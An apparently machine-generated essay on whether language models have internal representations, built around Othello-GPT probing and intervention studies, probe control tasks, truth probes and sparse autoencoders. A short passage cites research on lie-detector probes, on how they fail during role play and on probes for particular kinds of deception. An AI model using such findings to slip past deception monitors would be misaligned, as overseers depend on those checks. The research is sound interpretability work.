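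### Approximate retrieval

Other sceptics have proposed that models retrieve answers approximately. Yetman discusses the suggestion that they resemble fuzzy hash tables, which sort inputs into buckets by shared features and give every input in a bucket a similar output. For example, an English–French translation program could sort words by their pairs of neighbouring letters, with one bucket for "cat", whose output is *chat*, and another for "kitten", whose output is *chaton*. If the program were given "kitty", a word it had no entry for, it would output *chaton*, because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". An exact table would have no output for the new word.

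Yetman replies that this proposal describes one way representations might work rather than an alternative to them, because the translator chooses a bucket by comparing the new word with stored representations of letter pairs.

This conclusion is premature, because an exact look-up table also compares each input with stored entries. If the stored letter pairs are representations, the entries in a multiplication table would seem to be representations too, and look-up tables would no longer show how a system could work without them. Yetman could answer that only the fuzzy table tolerates small changes in its input, and that robust behaviour is one of the four conditions. But that would satisfy only people who already accept the conditions. A mechanical coin sorter drops coins into tubes according to their diameter, and it can sort worn coins it has never handled before. Most people would not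 say that it represents diameters, just as they would not say that a refrigerator represents its door as open.

The reply therefore proves that retrieval systems have representations only if we assume Yetman's definition. It is stronger as a challenge to the denier. Calling a model a fuzzy hash table doesn't show that it lacks representations. The denier still has to explain why the features it sorts by don't count as representations, and needs one of the stricter conditions to do so.

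Even someone who accepts the reply may not get the representations they hoped for, because the translator's buckets represent spelling at most. The translator would put "kitchen" in the kitten bucket, since the two words share "ki", "it" and "en", and would translate "kitchen" as *chaton*.

### Compression

The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the computer displaying it fills the gaps with something plausible. If language models do the same with text, their output will look original because it rarely matches the source word for word, even though the models haven't reasoned about anything.

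Prediction and compression are closely related. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely tokens, so a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If a model gave "are" a probability of 1/2 and "are" came next, recording it would take 1 bit, compared with 10 bits if the model had given it a probability of 1/1,024. Training a model to predict text well therefore also trains it to compress text well. Yetman concludes that compression may be how models come to have representations and is not an alternative to having them.

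Whether that is right depends on how the model compresses. A zip program replaces repeated strings with pointers to the first copy. It can shorten an astronomy textbook considerably, although nothing in the program stands for a planet. A table of planetary positions could instead be compressed by writing down the planets' starting points and the laws of motion, which would be much more like a representation. Chiang's comparison fits both methods, so it neither explains how a model could succeed without representations nor provides evidence that models have them.

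### Many narrow rules

A more serious rival explanation is that a model succeeds by using many heuristics, or rules that each work in a limited range of cases. Unlike stored answers, these rules can apply to inputs that were not in the model's training data.

In 2019, researchers tested how well BERT, an early language model, could decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT apparently relied partly on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "The dog chased the cat" implies "The cat chased the dog". The rule gave good results on the usual tests, but BERT failed a test designed so that the rule would give wrong answers.

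Yetman grants that success alone doesn't show whether a system uses representations or narrow rules. For example, if Maha finds her way from work to her children's school for the first time, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn or followed a rule, such as "take every right turn", that happens to work in her part of town. This weakens Yetman's own argument by elimination. Showing that a model is not a look-up table doesn't establish that it has representations, because narrow rules could still explain its success.

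A model that follows narrow rules could still have representations. BERT's rule needs some state that registers whether the second sentence's words all occur in the first. That state might represent the overlap between the sentences even if nothing in BERT represents whether one sentence follows from another. A denier who appeals to narrow rules therefore has to show that the rules work without any such states, which requires looking inside the network.

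### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known attempt to do so used the board game Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each disc so that it traps at least one line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change many of those colours.

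In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network with the same basic design as a language model. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its training data were 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3". The researchers never gave the network the rules or a description of the board, and the tokens did not indicate that C4 is next to C5. The move the network rated most likely was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

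To find out whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without a quarter of the game tree, removing every game that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. They tested it on games with all four openings, and its top choice was legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the network trained on everything. About a quarter of the test games would have opened with C5, so even if all the errors came from those games, the error rate there would have been only about 0.08%.

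No table of whole games could do this. Yetman adds that many of the boards in the test were new to the network, which slightly overstates the case. Li and colleagues point out that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so games with other openings may have reached some of the same positions. This overlap doesn't help the table much, because the network receives only moves. To look up an answer by board, it would first have to work out the board, which the denier says it doesn't do. The test doesn't rule out narrow rules, though, because a rule about what happens when someone plays on A4 works equally well after any opening.

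#### Finding the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. More complex, non-linear probes got the error rate down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the possibility that such a probe has learned enough about Othello to work out the state of the board from a list of moves it reads in the activations. The representation of the board would then be in the probe, not in the network.

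A later result made this much less likely. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The lower figure is close to what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest. To get from "mine" to "black", one also has to know whose turn it is and combine the two facts, which a linear probe can't do. The network had been tracking the discs by owner rather than by colour, which the first researchers had not thought to test. Since a linear probe is far too simple to work out an Othello position from a list of moves, the network must have done most of the computation.

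#### Changing the board

Both groups also tested whether the network used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations partway through a game, in small steps, until their probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal one it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12.

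They repeated the experiment with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the hardest for any account based on stored sequences to explain, because the network predicted the right moves for these boards even though it could not have stored a sequence leading to them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer and found 0.10 errors per position. When they added the direction for "empty", which in effect erased a disc from the board, they found 0.02 errors per position.

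### Rules that work out squares

These experiments left open how the network works out the state of the squares from the moves, and the legal moves from the state of the squares. The 2024 report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, from a training programme that Nanda ran, investigated both steps. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many separate heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

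They found, for example, that the network applies roughly this rule in its first layers: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is often wrong, and in those cases the correct owners emerge only in later layers. The researchers think that the network adds up many such rules, so their errors tend to cancel out.

Something similar seems to happen when the network works out which moves are legal. There are 1,036 local arrangements of discs that make some move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. In three of the later layers, single neurons responded to particular groups of these arrangements and to almost nothing else. Together, these neurons covered about three-quarters of the arrangements. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the corresponding move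 became slightly less likely and the others hardly changed. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

A neat step-by-step procedure for applying the rules of Othello may never have been available to Othello-GPT. Someone following a game with a real board updates it after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a commenter on the report explains that it cannot compute each board from its finished version of the previous one, because by the time that version exists, the network's processing of the next move has already passed the same layer. Another commenter notes that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran all its steps at once.

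More importantly, the network uses these rules to work out the state of the board, so they are not an alternative to representing it. The rule about A4 produces information about who owns B4, C4 and D4, which the probes detect and the interventions change. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's project, describes similar rules, which apply when a certain number of discs in one direction have to flip before the next disc of the other colour. The network probably doesn't represent the rules, just as Maha can have a habit of turning right without representing that habit, but it may still represent the squares.

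The evidence that the network uses a representation of the board is weaker late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares were first correct with the layer at which the legal moves were. From about the thirtieth move, the network increasingly computed the legal moves before it had the whole board right. By then fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be enough. But flipping a disc late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors per position. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, so a denier might be only partly right about how it finds a particular move.

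### Does the board help with anything else?

A person who can picture an Othello board can use that picture for more than finding legal moves, such as judging who is winning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of networks by training them a little further on a new task and examining how they generalised from a few examples.

For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. A network that relied on the board should give two lists of moves the same label whenever they lead to the same position, and should not tend to give different positions the same label. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and scored the results on a scale from 0, for no better than chance, to 1. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT, already trained to predict legal moves, scored 0.70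 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network with the same design but no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict legal moves had not taught the network to rely on the board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to group boards by their legal moves, since different boards can allow the same ones. Its scores support this, as it was worse at telling apart boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63). When they trained another type of network to draw the whole board, it often got some discs wrong without changing the legal moves.

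They ran a similar test on planets. After training on ten million simulated solar systems, a network predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. When a simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

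These results don't show that the networks represent nothing. Kepler also lacked Newton's law, yet he predicted orbits from ellipses and certainly represented the positions of the planets. The orbit test shows that a network can predict planets well without representing the forces on them, and the Othello test suggests that a network represents less about the board than the probes imply. A network that groups boards by their legal moves could still be representing those moves.

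The results are a bigger problem for Yetman, who expects a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks, than for Harding, who allows that a state may represent the board only for the task of predicting moves. But Vafa and colleagues also report a result that favours Yetman. They trained networks to predict which player had more discs on the board. Networks like Othello-GPT were right 96% of the time if they had first been trained to predict moves, compared with 75% if they had not. Prior training also helped with predictions about the edges of the board and its top and bottom halves. Something the networks had learned about moves was evidently useful for predictions about discs, even if it did not show up when the labels were random.

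### From a board game to language

Othello-GPT has never processed English, so it is not obvious what we can learn from it about language models. But it was trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and it came to keep track of a board it had never been shown. This refutes one general argument for denial, that a network trained this way could never develop anything beyond a record of which items tend to go together.

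It doesn't follow that language models do anything similar. An Othello position fully determines which moves are legal, and the board has only 64 squares, whereas nothing comparable determines what a person will write next. The training games were also free of mistakes, while much of what people write is false or confused. According to the report on heuristics, Othello-GPT may also be atypical because it has far more capacity than the game requires, so it can easily store many separate rules.

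Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the features they learned were very similar. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network. But the researchers trained these models on Othello moves, so the experiment doesn't show what language models have learned from text.

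In a 2022 paper, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a model trained on ordinary text. According to Yetman, they gave a GPT model sixty examples, each with a colour's code followed by its name. The code is the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. They then asked the model to name colours from a different part of the spectrum, and the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. Since the model might have memorised such codes from the web, they also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, and 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random.

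The results of the rotated test are hard to explain by stored pairs, because the pairs were new. The model must have carried over something about how colours relate to one another. However, it still failed nearly two-thirds of the time, although the scoring was strict and would have marked "wine" wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". The evidence is also purely behavioural and, like Maha's arrival at the school, has more than one possible explanation. The model could have used a map of the colours or some rule of thumb for extending a pattern of numbers, so the test supports representation much less directly than the Othello interventions do.

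Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their planet test on three language models that were among the most advanced in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a physics student might not have thought to use Newton's law either. Since the models had surely encountered the law many times in training, the test mainly shows that they didn't recognise an occasion to use it.

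### Memorising and generalising

Language models memorise a good deal. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, pick up statistics about short sequences, and exploit shallow correlations. Yetman accepts that models sometimes work like look-up tables, and cites findings that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data. According to a 2025 study that Yetman also cites, memorisation depends mostly on attention in the later layers, while the earlier layers matter more for generalising.

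Networks can also move from memorising to a more general method. In grokking, a network apparently just memorises its training examples for a long time and does badly on new ones, then rather suddenly starts to get the new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network usually becomes simpler by some measures during this change, as if it had replaced a long list with something shorter that generates the same answers. They think that memorised facts, shallow rules and more general mechanisms operate side by side in a trained language model.

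If so, "Is a language model a look-up table?" is a poor question, because the answer varies from task to task. A model might recite the opening of a famous novel from memory but choose the right verb for a new sentence by a more general method. This is a problem for anyone who holds that no state of any language model is a representation, since memorisation would have to explain every success, and it plainly doesn't. But a realist who has found a representation behind one ability also can't assume that there is one behind another.

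### How the two sceptics would describe Othello-GPT

Someone who denies that language models have representations can accept all the Othello experiments, but can no longer say that the network merely retrieves stored games. Saying that it follows narrow rules isn't enough either, because many of those rules work by determining which player holds which square.

The denier might say instead that the states are about moves, not a board. Every legal list of moves determines a board, so a state that correlates with "this disc is mine" correlates equally well with "the moves so far belong to the set that makes this disc mine". The network was never shown a disc, so the denier can ask why we should prefer the first description. The impossible boards provide one reason. No list of legal moves leads to them, so there is no set of games for the network's altered state as a whole to be about, but we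 can easily say which board it matches. The denier can reply that each square has its own set of games, and that the intervention merely combined sets that never occur together. This reply is consistent, but considerably more complicated than saying the states are about a board. It also grants that the states are about something, so it would only limit what the network represents. To deny that the network represents anything, the denier needs a stricter condition, such as Ramsey's demand that a state recognisably do the job of a representation.

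Eliminativism is easier to defend. An eliminativist can report the central finding without the word "represent" by saying that adding a certain list of numbers to the activations changes the predicted moves from those legal on one board to those legal on another. This description mentions boards only because the researcher uses them to specify the two sets of moves.

Othello-GPT may even be a better example of harm for the eliminativist than the brain scientists were. People have argued over whether the network has a "world model" or "a bag of heuristics" as if it couldn't have both, but the evidence suggests that it uses the heuristics to work out the board. If they had asked only which states change which predictions, and how far this carries over to new tasks, they might have noticed sooner that both sides could be right. A realist can answer that the idea of a represented board led researchers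 to look for one in a network trained on lists of moves, and to look again, in terms of "mine" and "yours", when the first simple probes failed.

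## What do tests of a model's internal states show?

The case that Othello-GPT keeps track of a board rests on two kinds of test. Researchers used probes to find information about the squares in the model's activations, and they changed the moves it predicted by intervening on those activations. Yetman matches these tests to different conditions for representation: probes help show whether a state carries information that the system could exploit, and interventions help show whether the state plays a role in what the system does. Either test can succeed when the model doesn't use the state, or fail when the model relies on it heavily. Realists and deniers therefore need to know what they can conclude from a success or a failure before they use such results.

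### Information that is there but out of reach

Taken literally, Yetman's information condition is almost impossible to fail, because it requires only some mutual information. The words "The keys to the cabinet" carry the full bit about whether their subject is plural. The network computes its activations from those words, so the activations can't carry more information about the subject than the words do, but they will usually carry some, even if the network scrambles it badly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to encryption. An encrypted document carries as much mutual information about its topic as the original, because mutual information doesn't measure how hard the document is to decode.

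They prefer to measure usable information. The researcher chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes, and finds the one that best predicts a property Y from the activations R. If f[R](Y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the right answer, then:

H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, well-encrypted text scores about zero, while the plural state scores high because a simple probe can easily decode it.

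Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of the probe family V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network holds information, and they don't say which family is correct. An eliminativist might welcome this, since it seems to make the amount of information in a state depend on the researcher. But the network's later layers limit the choice, because they have to do the decoding if anything does. A probe stands in for those layers, and most problems with probing come from the differences between the probe and the layers.

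### When the probe does the work

A probe can be better at a task than the layers it stands in for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success might come from the probe itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "keys" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

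| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one at labelling real parts of speech, but more than 21 points more accurate at memorising nonsense labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

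*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had marked it as the most selective available. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels must be due to the probe alone. This doubt seems right, because activations that preserve the identity of each word make any list of word labels easier to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to send the right labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe memorises random labels, this number is high even when the probe's answers are correct.

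Researchers can also adapt the control to a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when the researchers patched them in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

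A control task helps to rule out memorisation, but a selective probe may still have found something that merely accompanies the property it was trained to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes an experiment by Ravichander and others, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied. Tracking that property could not have helped with the models' task, yet probes learned to predict it from their activations. A denier can therefore accept a probe's success and reply that the model does not use the information.

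### When the probe finds nothing

Simple probes are the right choice for avoiding false positives, but their simplicity also means that their failures prove little. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt, in which a child getting lost tells us little about whether an adult would. *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that the choice of optimiser and the probe's starting weights can also obscure what the activations contain.

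Sometimes information that seems absent from a model's internal states turns up when researchers test for it differently. Earlier comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, another language model. Hewitt and colleagues measured what each layer adds to what can be guessed from the word alone. They gave one probe the word's initial embedding together with the layer's activations, gave another probe only the embedding, and subtracted the second score from the first. By this measure, the information that comes from context lasted much deeper into the network, and only the information already in the embedding had faded. Similarly, simple probes failed on Othello-GPT until somebody used them to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

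Yetman recommends using many probes, and thinks that if they all fail, we have strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the probes differ. A hundred linear probes for black and white would all have failed on Othello-GPT for the same reason, so together they would have provided little more evidence than one. Belinkov notes that researchers must choose a property before probing for it, so a failure rules out at most the properties they thought of, in the forms their probes can read.

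### Probes for truth

The best-known failure is in detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and six sets of statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". According to Yetman, the probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time. None of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some that did, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell sharply, sometimes below chance. Herrmann and Levinstein later reported that on one set of common facts it fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

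A probe that ignored the word "not" would have given each negated statement the same verdict as the original. If it was right about 85% of the original statements, it would have been right about only 15% of their negations. Scores near 50% suggest instead that "not" alters whatever the probe was reading without reversing it.

Another method, by Burns and others, seemed to avoid the problem because it didn't need a list of truths. It searched the activations for a feature that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. A model with coherent beliefs shouldn't hold both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it isn't, even though nobody knows which is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. They explain that many properties other than truth pass the same test. For example, if a statement about the plot of a consistent novel is true in the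 story, its negation is false in the story, and vice versa.

Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that their probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in others. This is a good reason to reject the claim that these probes had found a representation of truth, but only a weak reason to think that the model had no such representation, and no reason to think that it represented nothing at all. Yetman adds that even an indirect correlation can be useful. For example, neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, and the brain uses their responses as information about objects.

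Herrmann and Levinstein say that the result prompted Marks and Tegmark, among others, to search for states that treat truth consistently when statements are negated or combined. Whether models have such states is still an open question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is about whether directions for truth remain consistent when statements undergo logical transformations, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) is about failures during role play and the same worry about spurious correlations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours probes for particular kinds of deception, which would mean moving away from the hope of one general lie detector. If different situations need different probes, that again counts only against a single, general representation of truth.

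### Changing the state

An intervention avoids the worst problem with probes, because the model's own later layers decode the activations. Belinkov describes two studies with contrasting results. In 2018, Giulianelli and others trained a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural, and used it to nudge a language model's activations towards the right answer. This made little difference to the model's predictions in general, but improved them on sentences designed to test agreement. In 2021, Elazar and others trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process with new probes on what was left. They concluded that a property can be easy for probes to find even when removing it does little harm to the model's word predictions.

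Realists and deniers can both learn from these results. Models do seem to use the plural state, which agrees with what Lasri and colleagues found when they erased grammatical number. But Elazar's results show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that a model uses a state, so anyone who makes that claim has to test it.

#### Why no effect does not mean no role

Yetman argues that a state can contribute to a model's behaviour even if removing it changes nothing. His example is a house that burns down on a night when it is hit by both a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough to destroy it. Preventing the grease fire would not have saved the house, but the grease fire still helped to burn it down. Such redundancy is common in neural networks. Some training methods encourage it, for example by switching off random parts of the network so that it can't rely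 too much on any one of them.

Unlike a house fire, a model can be rerun, so Yetman's remedy is to remove each candidate cause in turn. If the house burns down without the grease and again without the lightning, Yetman says, the fire had more than one sufficient cause. But the house would also burn down both times if neither mattered and an arsonist set the fire. Telling these cases apart requires removing both causes together and seeing whether the house survives. In a network, the number of tests grows quickly, since 20 candidate states have over a million combinations. So when an intervention on one state has no effect, a denier may conclude only that the model can work without that state on that occasion.

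#### Why an effect does not identify the content

Harding points out that one vehicle can carry several contents. If researchers erase the plural state and the model then gets verbs wrong, they may also have erased something else it needed, such as the difference between nouns and verbs. She therefore proposes, as a control condition, that a probe for the other property should give the same answers after the intervention as before. If it does, the researchers can be more confident that they changed only what they meant to. If it doesn't, Yetman says, they have at least learned that the two kinds of information are tied together in one vehicle.

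This check uses probes, so it has the same limits they do, and it covers only the other properties that somebody thought to test for. If a state also carries information about another property, it is harder to say *what* the state represents. That doesn't suggest the state represents nothing, since a weather map can represent both rain and wind.

#### Conditions that these tests don't reach

Interventions also bear on Harding's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent. When shifting a state towards "singular" corrects a wrong verb, as in the experiment by Giulianelli and others, the result shows only that the state caused the verb. It is natural to add that the state had been wrong, but the experiment does not establish whose standard made the verb wrong.

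Tests of a model's internal states are even less able to establish a history of selection, as the example of the randomly filled file showed. To find out whether training kept a state because it was useful, researchers would have to study the training itself.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A probe finds only what somebody went looking for. Sparse autoencoders, a form of what researchers call dictionary learning, are supposed to remove this limitation by producing a list of candidates without being told what to find. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network. It turns a model's activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

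z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to reduce both the error |x − x̂|² and the sum of the entries in z. Keeping the sum small forces the autoencoder to describe each activation pattern with only a few nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers label the entry by reading the texts that make it large.

In 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic did this with activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Yetman reports that they found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure and brain sciences, among many others. They steered the model by fixing an entry at an artificial value while the model ran. When they set the bridge entry to ten times its original value, Claude brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge. When asked for the most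 interesting science, the model normally answered "physics", but it answered "neuroscience" when they turned up the entry for brain sciences.

Yetman thinks that such features appear to meet all four conditions on representation. The steering makes it hard to maintain that "bridge" is only a label the researchers gave the direction, because the effect on the output matches the label. But it tests the direction only at an extreme value, which may never occur when Claude reads ordinary text. To show that the direction plays a role in ordinary behaviour, researchers would want to turn it down and find that Claude's answers about the bridge get worse while its other answers don't.

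Researchers have since become more cautious about sparse autoencoders. Yetman still calls dictionary learning promising and easier to apply to very large models than probing, but also cites 2025 work by Wu and others as evidence that probes detect representations more reliably, and quotes Millière and Buckner's complaint that the method "lacks robust theoretical grounding". In 2026, Anthropic's researchers mainly used the Jacobian lens to read words from Claude's internal states.

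Feature splitting is a further difficulty. The number of features an autoencoder finds, and how fine-grained they are, depends on settings the experimenter chooses. A small autoencoder might have one feature for the bridge, and a larger one separate features for the bridge in fog and the bridge in films. Williams and colleagues would choose between such results according to the researcher's purpose. Feature splitting is poor evidence for the denier, because a city map is still a map whether it is cut into four sheets or forty. It helps the eliminativist somewhat more, because it is hard to count or identify representations if nothing settles where one ends and the next begins.

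### Results that a denier might use

#### Untrained networks

One way to check a test is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. According to Belinkov, probes can decode a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights. This is possible because a random network still gives different words different embeddings and mixes them, so different texts produce different activations.

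The same worry applies to sparse autoencoders. If texts about a bridge share words that other texts lack, they may produce a common activation pattern even in a network with random weights. An autoencoder could find that pattern and a researcher could label it, but the label would reflect the texts rather than anything the network had learned. On Millikan's account, the activation pattern would represent nothing, because no training has selected it for anything.

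This shows that being easy to name or decode is a weak test of representation. It doesn't show that trained networks lack representations, because researchers can compare them with untrained ones. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes for the Othello board made far more errors on an untrained network than on the trained one, and this difference needs an explanation. No one would expect an untrained network to produce sensible text about the Golden Gate Bridge if researchers amplified one of its directions.

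#### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An intervention can succeed by opening a route to the output that the model never takes by itself. Simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose that an activation pattern includes two numbers, *a* and *b*:

- *a* is +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but no later layer reads it.
- *b* is 0 after every ordinary subject, but if it ever became negative, a later layer would make the model write "is".

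Suppose a model has a state *a* that is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones but has no effect on its output, and a state *b* that is always 0 but would affect the verb if it changed. The model normally chooses its verbs using some other state. A probe that reads *a* + *b* will be right every time, because *b* is always 0. To turn "plural" into "singular", researchers move the activations along the probe's direction, lowering *a* and *b* equally until the sum falls from +1 to −1. Now *a* is 0 and *b* is −1, so the model writes "is". Both the probe and the intervention succeed, although the model normally uses neither *a* nor *b* to choose its verbs.

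The result would mislead a realist who took the combined direction to be the model's representation of number. The researchers could catch the mistake by noticing that they had produced a combination, 0 and −1, that no real sentence produces. They could also copy in the values from a real singular sentence, −1 and 0, and see that the verb does not change. The same suspicion applies to any steering that uses extreme values, including the experiment with the bridge.

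But the mistake concerns where the representation is. Before anyone interfered, the model in this example already wrote "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones, so something in it must have carried the difference. A denier can use the example to discredit a particular finding, but still has to account for the state that does carry the difference.

#### Mappings that can make anything fit

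Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm, such as one that first works out whether the subject is singular or plural and then picks the verb form. Researchers propose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, here the number of the subject. They run the model on two sentences, copy the activations that supposedly hold the number from one run into the other, and check whether the verb changes as it would if they had switched the variable in the algorithm.

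According to a 2025 argument, this test becomes trivial if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated. As long as different sentences leave different activations, a powerful enough mapping can identify the sentence from the activations, compute the subject's number itself, and output "plural". If researchers switch the variable to "singular", the mapping can supply the activations that the model would have had after the same sentence with a singular subject, and the model will write "is". The model would therefore pass the test even if it chose its verbs from a list of memorised sentences. Hewitt and Liang had made a similar point about probes, that a sufficiently expressive one "could learn *any* task" from activations that preserve the whole input.

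This result is also about the test, and it doesn't undermine evidence for representations that was found without very flexible mappings. For example, Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's moves by adding a single direction for "mine" or "yours", and that addition can't work out an Othello position for the network.

The dependence of these results on the choice of mapping can help the eliminativist more than the denier. If a simple mapping shows that a network contains one set of variables and a complicated mapping shows that it contains any set at all, then we need a reason to allow some mappings and not others. A realist might answer that a mapping is allowed only if it picks out differences that the later layers can detect, because the network can't use any others. This seems to be the right kind of answer, but it's a condition on what counts as a representation, not an experimental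 finding. It also rules out fewer mappings than one might hope, because the later layers of a large model can do a lot of decoding themselves.

### What a failed test is worth

One sound counterexample would refute the claim that no large language model has representations. Failed tests can't prove that claim, however many there are, because each covers only one model, one property and one method, and a state that nobody has examined might still be a representation.

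A counterexample can refute a denier's argument without refuting the denial itself. Suppose a denier names a necessary condition for representation, such as being able to misrepresent, and argues that no state of a model meets it. If researchers find a state that does, they have refuted the argument, but the state may still not be a representation, just as a shape with four sides may not be a square. To refute the denial, they need a state that meets sufficient conditions for representation, ones the denier has no good reason to reject. Yetman's conditions would do if they were right, so it matters a lot whether refrigerators meet them.

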